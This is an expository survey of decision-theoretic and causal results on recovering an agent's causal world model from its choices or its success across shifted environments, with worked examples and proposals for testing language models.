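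Bets can reveal beliefs about things the chooser doesn't otherwise care about, such as whether the indicator light comes on. However, the result is a graph with probabilities, whereas Halpern and Piermont's theorem gives an equation for each variable. Schenone also assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability, which rules out a lamp that always matches its switch. Schenone intends the axioms as norms for an analyst's statistical model and considers it irrelevant whether people follow them.

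In Ellis and Thysen (2022), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, the observer changes the data that the chooser sees. Their example is a doctor choosing between two treatments for Alzheimer's disease, using records of 80 simulated patients. Some patients have plaque in the brain, some have tangles and some have both:

| | Number of patients | Share who are healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 60% |
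| Plaque only | 10 | 70% |
| Tangles only | 10 | 20% |
| Both | 30 | 30% |

Treatment A nearly always prevents plaque, and treatment B nearly always leads to it. In the records, a quarter of patients on A and three quarters of those on B have tangles. A doctor who believes that the treatment also influences tangles expects the same rates in her own patients, and predicts that 50 per cent will be healthy on A and 40 per cent on B. Another doctor believes that tangles came first and influenced which treatment patients received. She expects half of her patients to have tangles on either treatment, and predicts that 40 per cent will be healthy on A and 50 per cent on B. The first doctor therefore chooses A and the second chooses B, so each choice reveals whether the doctor believes that treatment influences tangles.

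Ellis and Thysen prove that a person's choices across a finite number of carefully designed datasets can reveal the outcome they care about, the confounders they adjust for, and the shortest causal chains leading from their action or a confounder to the outcome. If a doctor is indifferent between treatments whenever plaque is unrelated to everything else in the data, all the causal chains in her model must run through plaque. Longer chains may remain hidden because they don't affect her predictions.

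This method has two advantages for testing LLMs. A prompt can easily contain a table of data, and the method allows some random variation in choices because only the most frequent choice has to maximize predicted utility. But Ellis and Thysen assume that the chooser never revises its causal graph in response to the data. An LLM might well revise its graph, which would then change from one dataset to the next.

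### Ranking every plan

Halpern and Piermont's paper is purely mathematical and doesn't test whether LLMs satisfy the axioms. The theorem assumes that, given any two actions, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. With only a switch and a lamp, there are nine interventions, because the agent can turn each one on, turn it off or leave it alone. A plan picks one intervention for each of the four atoms, so there are 9⁴ = 6,561 plans and about 21.5 million pairs of plans. Adding a third variable with two values raises the number of plans to 27⁸, or about 282 billion.

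Nobody could ask an LLM about all of these. But if the prompt makes clear that both the switch and the lamp are off, only the nine interventions matter, and they form 36 pairs. For larger problems, researchers could fit a causal model to a sample of pairs and test it on the others, as Mazeika and colleagues did with utilities. A failure on complicated plans would be hard to interpret, because the LLM may have misread a plan with five nested conditions.

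An LLM forced to pick an option will answer every question, but its answers may not reflect a preference. Cancellation is a more serious test because it requires that wording not affect the choice at all. In the portfolio experiments, rewording a prompt greatly changed some models' aversion to risk, which suggests that some LLMs would fail this test.

### Uncertainty about the equations

An agent may know what it wants but be unsure how the world works. Suppose the chooser thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the bulb is dead. Flipping the switch then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8. Flipping it and making sure the lamp is on is worth 9, and flipping it and keeping the lamp off is worth −1. Neither is exactly as good as flipping the switch and leaving the lamp alone, so the chooser violates definiteness even though it is perfectly rational.

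The remedy is to include the state of the bulb as an outside factor. Plans can then depend on whether the bulb works, and in each case the effect of the switch is certain. Halpern and Piermont note that this method can express any uncertainty about the equations, but may not suit applications where the set of variables is fixed in advance. To use it with an LLM, the observer would have to guess everything the LLM might be unsure about. Halpern and Piermont conjecture that dropping their model uniqueness axiom would allow for uncertainty about the equations. That would not cover the chooser who is unsure about the bulb, because that chooser violates a different axiom, definiteness.

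*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent that assigns probabilities to several causal models and updates them as it sees the results of its actions. In one example, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. It expects a utility of 9 from the ritual and 0 from skipping it, so it never skips it and never discovers its mistake. Its choices could satisfy all five axioms, in which case the observer would recover a false causal model.

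In another example, the agent believes that one of two actions succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both succeed half the time. Whichever action it repeats eventually looks worse, so it switches between them forever. An observer who combined its early and late choices into one ranking would find contradictions, even though the agent updates its beliefs correctly.

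An LLM working on a long task also sees the results of its actions, so in a fair test each question would come in a new conversation with the same evidence. This would not remove all variation, because a model's belief about a case can change with its reasoning, as Smolin and Wilder found. If beliefs about causes vary in the same way, the LLM may use a different set of equations to answer each question.

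### Exact indifference and noisy choices

All the axioms except cancellation depend on exact indifference, which LLMs rarely show. None of the twelve models in the portfolio experiments reliably gave two identical portfolios equal probabilities. The experimenter therefore has to decide how small a difference must be to count as indifference. In the lamp example, the limit must be below 1, because otherwise do(Y = 1), worth 10, would count as equal to do(Y = 1, X = 1), worth 9, and the false circle from the free switch would reappear.

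Small errors can also accumulate. Part of the proof replaces an intervention with a setting of every variable by adding one variable at a time. Each step relies on an indifference. If each indifference holds only to within 0.2, the errors over ten steps could add up to 2, twice the cost of flipping the switch.

Halpern and Piermont do not prove an approximate version of their theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee that an agent whose choices satisfy the axioms 99 per cent of the time is close to having a causal model. For budgets, the CCEI measures how far choices are from satisfying GARP. A similar score for causal models could be the smallest tolerance, in units of utility, at which some causal model fits every choice. The argument from competence allows for some error because it starts from regret.

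### Described and performed interventions

An LLM usually reads about an intervention instead of carrying it out, and ordinary language often doesn't distinguish interventions from observations. "The lamp is on" could mean that somebody lit it without using the switch or that somebody saw it was lit. In the second case, the switch is probably on too. An LLM that read do(Y = 1) this way would treat it as equivalent to do(Y = 1, X = 1), and the observer would wrongly conclude that the lamp controls the switch in the LLM's causal model. The prompt should therefore describe how the intervention works, for example that an electrician connects a battery to the lamp without touching the switch.

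If the prompt states that the switch controls the lamp, consistent answers may show only that the model understood the sentence. If the prompt leaves this out, the model can rely on what it learned about lamps in training, so it is hard to tell whether it could learn how something new works.

A model's stated choices may also differ from what it does. Zhou and Ackerman found that outcomes a model ranked highly failed to improve its writing. Giving the model tools that change a simulated device would test its actions directly. But an agent with tools normally acts in several steps, and Halpern and Piermont's theorem covers only single decisions. They leave sequences of actions to future work, noting only that for Stalnaker and Lewis's possible worlds, the theorem for sequences seems significantly more complicated than the one for single decisions.

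### What an experiment would ask

An experiment could use an invented machine with three parts, each either on or off, whose names reveal nothing about how they work. The prompt would include enough records of what happened when people changed each part to determine the machine's equations. It would also assign points to each part so that no two outcomes are worth the same. Each question would offer a choice between two interventions, presented in both orders and in several wordings.

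To test for indifference, the experimenter could add a half-point bonus to one option and then to the other. If the model chooses whichever option has the bonus, it values the two options within half a point of each other. This avoids relying on an even split of answers, which could also come from a bias towards the first option.

Some questions would need no knowledge of the machine. Centeredness requires the language model to be indifferent between doing nothing and turning off a part that is already off, but a model trained to be helpful might prefer to do something. Other questions would test the causal model itself. If the language model acts as if part A turns on B, and B turns on C, it should be indifferent between turning on A alone and turning on all three.

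The pattern of failures would help explain them. If the model's choices changed only with the wording of a plan, the model would violate cancellation, but its causal beliefs might still be stable. If it valued turning on A less than turning on A and B together, but more than turning on A and keeping B off, it would probably be unsure whether B would come on if A were turned on. The experimenter could check this by adding more records to the prompt. With enough evidence, a rational model should become less uncertain, and its choices should come closer to satisfying definiteness.

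## What success across many environments implies about causal knowledge

Suppose a doctor has noticed that dirty wounds and infections often occur together. She moves to a ward where nurses clean every wound on arrival. If dirt causes infection, fewer of her new patients will be infected, and she should prescribe fewer antibiotics. If infection makes wounds dirty, cleaning them won't reduce infections, and she should prescribe as before. Her old records fit both explanations, so if she prescribes well in the new ward, and in many other wards with different changes, she presumably knows what causes what.

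Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent with low regret in a large enough set of altered environments must have learned an approximate causal model of the original environment. Unlike Halpern and Piermont's theorem, which starts from axioms about preferences, theirs only requires the agent to perform well.

### The decision problem and its shifts

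The theorem describes a decision problem with a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram contains chance variables, which describe the environment, a decision, and a utility that depends on the decision and some of the chance variables. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe, and arrows between chance variables run from causes to effects. An SCM gives each variable an equation with outside factors, but here each chance variable has a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. An intervention do(x) removes the distributions of the variables it sets, so

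P(v | do(x)) = Π P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ), multiplied over all variables that x does not set,

for any list of values v that agrees with x.

The altered environments come from the local changes described earlier, such as fixing or flipping a variable or hiding it from the agent. Changes to a variable's value, called *local interventions*, can't depend on other variables, because that could create a causal cycle. For example, if dirt already depends on infection, making infection depend on dirt would create a cycle. An observer can therefore specify these interventions without knowing the causal graph. The observer can also mix two interventions, applying one with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q.

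Telling the agent which shift is in force makes its task easier, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because an agent that succeeds without being told could ignore the information and still succeed.

The theorem assumes that the chance variables include all their common causes and that the observer knows the utility function. The best policy must depend on the probabilities of the chance variables. The task must also be *unmediated*, meaning that the decision does not influence any chance variable that affects the utility. Labelling an X-ray is unmediated because the label doesn't change the patient.

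Under these assumptions, the best policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and its probabilities, for every variable that influences the utility. This holds for "almost all" decision problems, meaning that the exceptions would have probability zero if the problem's numbers were drawn at random from a smooth distribution. In one exception, a variable changes how widely the payoffs vary but not their average, so it never affects the best decision and can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

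If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, an observer can still recover an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for any goal that depends on the same variables. An agent that learned such a model while pursuing one goal could therefore, in principle, use it to pursue another.

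The result also implies that when the data fit both directions of causation, as the doctor's old records do, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all the shifts unless it makes further assumptions. LLMs may have an advantage over the doctor because their training text includes reports of experiments.

### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that treatment B is better than treatment A by 1 unit of utility in one setting, and that A is better by an unknown amount x in another. The agent knows only that the first setting has probability q. The expected advantage of B is

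q · 1 − (1 − q) · x,

which is zero when x = q/(1 − q). If an optimal agent chooses A when q is below 0.2 and B when it is above, then x = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

To turn x into a probability, suppose that A is better by 1 if the patient already has an infection and B is better by 1 if not. In the first setting, an intervention ensures that nobody has an infection. In the second, an intervention makes every wound dirty but does not control who gets infected. If p is the chance of infection in the second setting, A's expected advantage there is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Since this equals 0.25, p is 62.5 per cent.

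The observer can repeat the procedure with clean wounds and with wounds that nobody has altered. In both cases B is the better treatment to begin with, so the observer mixes in a setting where everybody has an infection:

| Unknown setting | Known setting | Probability of the known setting at the switch | Chance of infection in the unknown setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wound is dirty | Nobody has an infection | 0.2 | 62.5% |
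| Every wound is clean | Everybody has an infection | 0.375 | 20% |
| Wounds are as usual | Everybody has an infection | 0.21 | 37% |

Dirt must influence infection, because changing it changes the chance of infection. Infection can't also influence dirt, since the model allows no cycles. The last row then shows how common dirty wounds are. If 40 per cent of wounds are dirty, the overall chance of infection is 0.4 × 62.5 + 0.6 × 20 = 37 per cent. The observer has recovered the whole model using only choices between two treatments.

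In larger problems, the proof works backwards from the variables that directly affect the utility. It identifies their causes, then the causes of those causes, while interventions fix the variables that are not on the path.

### How regret blurs the switching point

An agent with regret of up to δ may choose the worse treatment whenever the two differ by no more than δ. In the first row of the table, a δ of 0.05 allows the agent to switch anywhere between q = 0.16 and q = 0.24. An observer who sees a switch at q = 0.2 can conclude only that the chance of infection with dirty wounds is between 59 and 66 per cent.

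This uncertainty can hide weak causes. Suppose the chance of infection with clean wounds is 60 per cent, and the agent switches where an optimal agent would. The observer can then only place that chance between 57 and 63 per cent, which overlaps with the range for dirty wounds, so the observer can't tell whether dirt matters. In such cases Richens and Everitt leave the arrow out, so their recovered graph may lack weak causes, but it has no false arrows as long as the regret bound holds.

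They tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with two binary hidden variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random between two decisions whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. Even when this limit was 30 per cent of the original difference in expected utility between the decisions, the procedure found the right direction of causation in about 90 per cent of environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

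The result may overstate how well the procedure works, because the simulated agent erred about equally often on either side of the true switching point. The procedure estimates that point from many choices, so most of these errors cancel out. If an LLM consistently leaned towards antibiotics, its errors would not cancel, and asking it more questions would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong switching point. The experiment also tests the recovery procedure rather than learning, since the simulation computed the agent's decisions from the true model.

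### Goals that take many steps

Agents usually change their environment as they work. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for such agents. The environment has a finite set of states, and each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another. The agent sees the full state, and every state can be reached from every other. Here, a world model is a set of estimates of these *transition probabilities*.

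The simplest goals are to reach a state now, at the next step or eventually. An observer can combine these into a sequence, or let the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a ten-step repair or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. This failure bound plays the role of regret.

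The recovery procedure again relies on finding a switch in the agent's behaviour. Suppose a worn button works with an unknown probability p each time the agent presses it. The observer asks the agent to raise a red or a green flag and then press the button ten times. The agent meets the goal if it raised the red flag and the button works at most k times, or if it raised the green flag and the button works more than k times. The flag it raises shows which outcome it is pursuing.

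If p is 0.3, the button has a 62 per cent chance of working more than twice in ten presses, so at k = 2 an optimal agent raises the green flag. It has a 35 per cent chance of working more than three times, so at k = 3 the agent switches to the red flag. The procedure estimates p as (k − ½)/10, using the k at which the agent switches, which gives 0.25. With 100 presses, the agent switches at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. As before, the switch point is less certain for a less reliable agent. With ten presses and a failure bound of 0.5, the agent might switch at k = 2, 3 or 4.

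In general, Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate any transition probability p with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten presses correspond to a depth of 21, because raising the flag counts as one sub-goal and each press as two. For p = 0.3, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
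| 5 | 0.34 | No useful limit |
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.05 |

Even an agent that succeeds at very deep goals only a tenth as often as possible must encode accurate probabilities, but success at five-step goals guarantees very little. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. With δ = 0.1 and a depth of 201, the possible error in the agent's estimate of a 1 per cent probability is slightly larger than the probability itself, so the agent may act as though the event never happens.

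Richens and colleagues tested a simpler procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. At every depth tested, they failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked well, and at a depth of 50 its average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. But these agents planned with explicit world models, so the experiment shows that an observer can extract such a model from behaviour, not that agents built without one would acquire it.

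### Short-sighted agents and new environments

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only outcomes at the next step. Even if such an agent always chooses the best action, its policy puts no limit on any individual transition probability. Suppose it presses button A whenever it wants the lamp on. It would do so if A worked 90 per cent of the time and button B worked 10 per cent of the time, or if both worked half the time and it broke the tie in favour of A. The choice still shows that A is at least as likely as B to turn the lamp on.

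The doctor also makes only one decision per patient, yet her choices reveal exact probabilities because the observer can mix settings in known proportions, which provides a scale for measuring the unknown probabilities. The observer of the short-sighted agent can change only its goal. Deeper goals provide a scale because the agent must compare the number of successes with a number the observer chooses.

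Adapting to new environments also requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose an action always leaves both a switch and a lamp on. An agent that knows this can plan perfectly without knowing whether the switch controls the lamp or the reverse. But if somebody removes the bulb, the agent needs to know which controls which to predict whether the switch will still come on. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a predictive model to succeed at many goals, and must also know the causal relations between variables that change at the same time to succeed under many shifts in its environment.

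### True probabilities and fitted beliefs

Representation theorems such as Halpern and Piermont's, or an older one by the statistician Leonard Savage, fit beliefs and utilities to an agent's preferences. The fitted beliefs need not be true. An observer can even fit beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random, for example by assuming it considers all actions equally good, although acting at random doesn't require knowledge of the environment.

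The competence theorems avoid this because they measure success in the real environment. The tribe with the morning ritual may choose consistently, but it would do better to skip the ritual, so it would fail a strict enough limit on regret. The theorems don't assume that the agent satisfies axioms of rationality, which Richens and colleagues say current agents violate. They do assume that the agent succeeds, and a perfectly consistent agent with false beliefs may fail.

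The same procedure can recover an agent's own beliefs if the agent nearly maximizes its chance of success according to its own world model, rather than its real chance of success. The error bound then applies to that model, whether or not it is accurate. This version may be more useful for an LLM with mistaken beliefs, but the observer has to assume that the LLM has a world model and acts on it fairly consistently.

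The good regulator theorem of 1970 supposedly showed that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Both papers object that this "model" can be trivial. A policy that takes the same action in every state can qualify, although it contains no information about how the system works.

### Whether language models meet the conditions

As in the tests of belief, an LLM may not adopt the utility function it is given. Suppose the LLM treats an unnecessary antibiotic as one and a half times as bad as an untreated infection, although the prompt weights them equally. It will prescribe A only when the chance of infection is above 60 per cent. In the first row of the table it would switch at q = 0.04 instead of 0.2, and an observer who assumed the equal weights in the prompt would calculate the chance of infection with dirty wounds as 52 per cent instead of 62.5. This behaviour counts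 as regret in the theorem, so the theorem still holds, but the observer needs to know the size of the regret before relying on the recovered probabilities.

Low regret over the whole family of shifts is probably the hardest condition to meet. The theorem requires it under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, including variables the model can't see, and a good average score does not establish that. In the stock-ordering experiment described earlier, recent models still fell well short of the reference policy, even though the experiment covered only one kind of environment. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, but not a complete causal model. This weaker claim seems more realistic for LLMs.

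Both papers tested their procedures on simulated agents rather than language models. An observer could apply the treatment procedure to an LLM by describing each mixture in a prompt. Halving the range of q after each answer would locate the switch to within 0.01 in seven questions. With ten two-valued variables, a complete causal model may need up to 5,120 probabilities, one for each variable under every combination of the other nine, which would take about 36,000 questions without repeats. That number is practical for an LLM, but noisy answers would require many repeats, and the LLM might misread complicated mixtures.

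The multi-step theorem has other conditions that LLM agents often don't meet. It assumes a deterministic policy, whereas LLMs usually sample their answers. It also assumes the agent sees the whole state of the environment, but an agent working on a company's computers sees only the files it has opened. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible when it sees only part of the state.

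### Decisions that influence the outcome

Answering a question about an X-ray is close to an unmediated task, but carrying out a treatment plan is not, because the LLM's decisions change whether patients recover. Richens and Everitt expect their theorems to extend to tasks like the second, since they see the assumption that tasks are unmediated mainly as a way to simplify the proofs.

A small example suggests that the same local interventions would not always be enough. Suppose that recovery is worth 1 and treatment A costs 0.1 more than treatment B, but the observer doesn't know how well either works. Compare two possible worlds:

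| | Recovery with A | Recovery with B | Better treatment as things are | If everybody or nobody recovers | If the outcome is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 80% | 50% | A by 0.2 | B by 0.1 | B by 0.4 |
| World 2 | 60% | 30% | A by 0.2 | B by 0.1 | B by 0.4 |

For every mixture of these interventions, the best treatment is the same in both worlds, so we can't tell which world is real even from an optimal agent's choices. We can still infer from those choices that A raises the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points. This causal knowledge is all the agent needs to choose well, but it is not the complete model that the original theorem guarantees.

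An extension would therefore need other shifts, further assumptions or a weaker conclusion. The multi-step theorem varies the agent's goals instead of using shifts. If the agent had to choose between "at most seven of the next ten patients on treatment A recover" and "more than seven recover", its choice would distinguish a recovery rate of 80 per cent from one of 60. The theorem covers decisions that influence the environment, but it identifies transition probabilities rather than a full causal graph.

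### Information in a policy and a model in use

Richens and Everitt describe a low-regret policy as informationally equivalent to an approximate causal model. Anyone who has the policy can answer the same questions about causes and effects as someone who has the model. This does not imply that the agent itself answers those questions or uses a causal model to decide.

For the three kinds of mixture in the treatment example, an agent could store the numbers 0.2, 0.375 and 0.21 and compare the relevant one with q. It would choose perfectly without representing wounds, infections or the link between them. It would never have to work out the chances of infection, although the observer can do so from the three numbers. An agent that handles many variables and unlimited mixtures can't store a separate answer for each case, so it needs a compact way to decide. A causal model is an obvious candidate,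 but the theorem does not show that it is the only one.

Richens and colleagues state this limit explicitly. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The causal information might not be in an LLM's weights. If the prompt lists the chances of infection, or the LLM uses an external program to calculate its decisions, the observer may recover a causal model that came from the prompt or the program.

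Richens and Everitt report follow-up tests in which researchers altered the Othello network's internal activity that represented the board. The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside its training distribution. This is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. But representing the current state is not enough for a world model in the sense of the multi-step theorem, which must also predict how actions change the state.

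Studying the inside of a system can also reveal knowledge that does not show in its behaviour. If an agent understands its environment but plans badly, its failures would prevent an observer from recovering what it knows, but a probe might still find it. However, researchers have to train probes, so it can be unclear how much of the world model is in the agent and how much is in the probe. The recovery procedures need no training and no access to the weights, so researchers could also use them on proprietary models.

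The difference between recoverable information and an internal model matters most outside the tested shifts. If a new ward uses a dressing that halves the risk from dirty wounds, an agent with a causal model can change one probability and work out a new decision. The agent with three stored numbers cannot tell which of them to change.

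## Testing a causal model of a language model by intervention

An observer who thinks that an LLM chooses actions for their consequences can draw a causal model of the whole system, with the LLM's decision as one variable. Each arrow in the model implies a prediction that the observer can test. For example, an arrow from the LLM's beliefs to its decision implies that changing the beliefs should sometimes change the decision. To test such predictions, the observer can intervene on the LLM's environment, the evidence it receives, or the activity inside its network.

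### Changing how actions affect the world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper uses a rock that happens to fit a pipe to illustrate output that is only accidentally optimal. The rock stops the water as well as an engineer's plug, but if someone made the pipe wider, the engineer would design a bigger plug and the rock would stay the same.

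Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so it lands in the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and in the opposite one otherwise. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent. Changing p or q can change the best choice:

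| Chance of landing where it chose (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

When p and q are both high or both low, a mouse that always turns right would do as well as one that seeks cheese. It would do badly when only one of them is high.

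Kenton's group represents such changes by giving every ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which determines how it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism variable for X is p, the one for U is q, and the one for D is the mouse's decision rule. Placing the mouse in the left-hand square once changes X but not p, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Changing the ice before a long series of trials changes p, and the mouse has time to learn about the new ice and settle on a new rule. In an ordinary structural causal model, changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, but an agent's decision rule depends on other mechanisms.

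### Finding the decision and the goal

Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. To test whether one variable directly influences another, the algorithm changes the first, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the second responds. When q is 0.9, lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 makes the mouse switch from right to left, so there is an arrow from p to the decision rule. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 when p is 0.75 also makes the mouse switch, so there is an arrow from q to the decision rule too. The same method finds the arrows from D to X and from X to U.

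The algorithm then checks whether the mouse values each variable for its own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese by tossing a coin, wherever the mouse lands, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, and its rule stops responding to p. The mouse therefore values its position only as a means to something else. The response to q cannot be explained in this way, because no other variable depends on U. But that response disappears if someone carries the mouse to a random square regardless of its choice, which shows that the mouse responds to q because its choice affects whether it gets the cheese.

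An arrow is *terminal* if it remains when the observer cuts the effects of the variable it starts from, and disappears when the observer cuts the effects of the variable it leads to. The arrow from q passes both checks. The algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow leads to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. D is therefore the decision, U is the utility and X is neither.

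Kenton's group proves that this procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions, some of which are demanding for an LLM. For example, the agent must choose the best policy after every change, and it must always break ties between equally good policies in the same way. If an LLM's choice between two equally good actions depends on the wording of the prompt, rewording the prompt to describe new ice could change its choice, and the observer might mistake this for a response to the ice.

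The algorithm can also mistake two agents for one when they share a goal. In one of the paper's examples, a robot helps a human without directly observing the human's preferences, and the algorithm attributes all of their decisions to a single agent. It could make the same mistake with a user and an assistant that has fully adopted the user's goal.

### Fixed weights and changing prompts

Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, because it is frozen after training and doesn't adapt when its actions have new effects. They do count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Likewise, they don't count an installed thermostat as an agent unless the people who designed it are included in the system.

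An LLM's weights are usually frozen too, but it can read in a prompt that the ice has changed. Whether this lets it adapt depends on what we mean by its policy. A new prompt can change the rule the LLM follows within one task, but not its whole mapping from possible prompts to actions. The narrower meaning fits better with how the paper treats people, whom it counts as agents partly because we can tell them in ordinary language that their actions will have different effects. The paper also accepts that which variables count as decisions depends on which ones the observer includes.

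However, the prompt and the world can change separately. Suppose an LLM plays the mouse, with the cheese usually on the right:

| Actual ice | Ice described in the prompt | Best choice | An LLM that only follows the description | An LLM that also learns from results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Right | Right | Right |
| Reversed | Reversed | Left | Left | Left |
| Reversed | Normal | Left | Right | Right at first, then left |
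| Normal | Reversed | Right | Left | Left at first, then right |

If the observer changes the ice and the description together, the two LLMs look the same. The observer can tell whether an LLM adapts to the actual effects of its actions only when the description doesn't match the ice. The LLM can adapt only if it has some record of earlier results.

*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that keeps such a record outside the LLM. The agent changes a field in a business database, looks for other changes that it didn't make, and writes down a rule, such as "editing a quantity changes the total". When the database's rules change, the agent revises its list. The LLM's weights stay the same and only the list changes, so the LLM adapts only together with its list, much as the thermostat adapts only together with its designers.

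An observer should also judge adaptation by what the LLM does, not by how it talks about the rules. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studied LLM agents in sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best bid is whatever the item is worth to the bidder. The study tested 20 changes to the agents' instructions or the way they bid, and the effects on the agents' language did not correspond to the effects on their bids. For example, a risk-averse persona increased language about risk by 70 percentage points and moved the average bid $1.51 further from the best one. Once an LLM had stated a plan, however, its language did predict the direction of that bid.

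### Changing the evidence in a causal puzzle

An agent can adapt to new ice by trial and error, without reasoning about causes. Puzzles test causal reasoning more directly, because the observer can change one piece of evidence and see whether the LLM's judgement changes as it should.

Many of these puzzles use a *collider*, which is an effect shared by two causes. In the kitchen example, smoke is a collider because both fire and burnt toast cause it. Fire and burnt toast are independent, so if we know nothing about smoke, learning that the toast is burnt shouldn't change how likely we think a fire is. But if we have already seen smoke, finding burnt toast should make fire seem less likely, because the toast accounts for the smoke. This is called *explaining away*.

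Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave 11 collider tasks to more than 20 LLMs and compared their answers with those of 48 undergraduates in an earlier experiment. The tasks were about the weather, the economy or society. In each task, the LLMs had to estimate the probability of one variable given the state of others. The prompts described what caused what but included no probabilities, so no single number was correct.

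The researchers then fitted a small causal model to each LLM's answers. In this model, called a leaky noisy-OR,

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) · (1 − m₁)^C₁ · (1 − m₂)^C₂.

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. In the original kitchen, b is 0 and both strengths are 1. If fire and burnt toast each still occur on 10 per cent of days, other values give weaker explaining away:

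| Unmentioned causes (b) | Strength of each cause (m) | Chance of fire, given smoke but no burnt toast | Chance of fire, given smoke and burnt toast | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 10% | 90 points |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 48% | 12% | 36 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 14% | 11% | 3 points |

In the experiment, explaining away was about 10 points for people and typically much more for the LLMs. Most of the LLMs also correctly treated the two causes as independent when they had no information about the effect, but people and a minority of the LLMs did not.

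Weak explaining away, which Dettki and colleagues regard as a human bias, is reasonable for anyone who thinks that unmentioned causes are common, as the table shows. The values fitted to people's answers suggest that they did think so. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered almost as if the stated causes always produced the effect and nothing else ever did. The researchers acknowledge that the prompts did not say whether to consider other causes. People's failure to treat the causes as independent is harder to defend, because unmentioned causes of smoke don't make fire and burnt toast more likely to occur together.

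To check whether one causal model could explain all of an LLM's answers, the researchers fitted it to ten of the eleven tasks, predicted the answers to the remaining one, and repeated this for every task. Several LLMs were about as predictable as people or more so, particularly when they reasoned step by step. The researchers also replaced the variable names with random strings or added irrelevant sentences to the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers barely changed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's varied much more unless it reasoned first. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many LLMs, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

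The LLMs in the experiment are no longer current, and all the tasks used the same three-variable structure. Because the prompts stated which variables cause which, the results show that many LLMs can apply a given causal structure consistently, but not that they can discover one.

### Working out the structure from correlations

Discovering a causal structure seems to be harder. In the Corr2Cause benchmark, an LLM reads which variables are correlated and which are independent, then judges whether a causal claim follows. GPT-4 got an F1 score of 29.1 out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted claims that are correct) and recall (the share of correct claims that are accepted). A small LLaMA model trained on over 200,000 examples reached 92.0, but such trained models do much worse when only the variable names change.

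Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the usual training methods make this failure unavoidable. Their theorem is about predictors that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. If the similarity between two answers' features is at least 1 − δ, their scores can differ by at most

B · κ · √(2δ),

where B limits the size of the weights and κ the size of the features. With B = 10 and κ = 1, the largest possible difference is 2 when δ is 0.02, but only 0.2 when δ is 0.0002. The more variables there are, the more the descriptions of two slightly different structures overlap, so the right answer can beat the wrong one only by a smaller margin.

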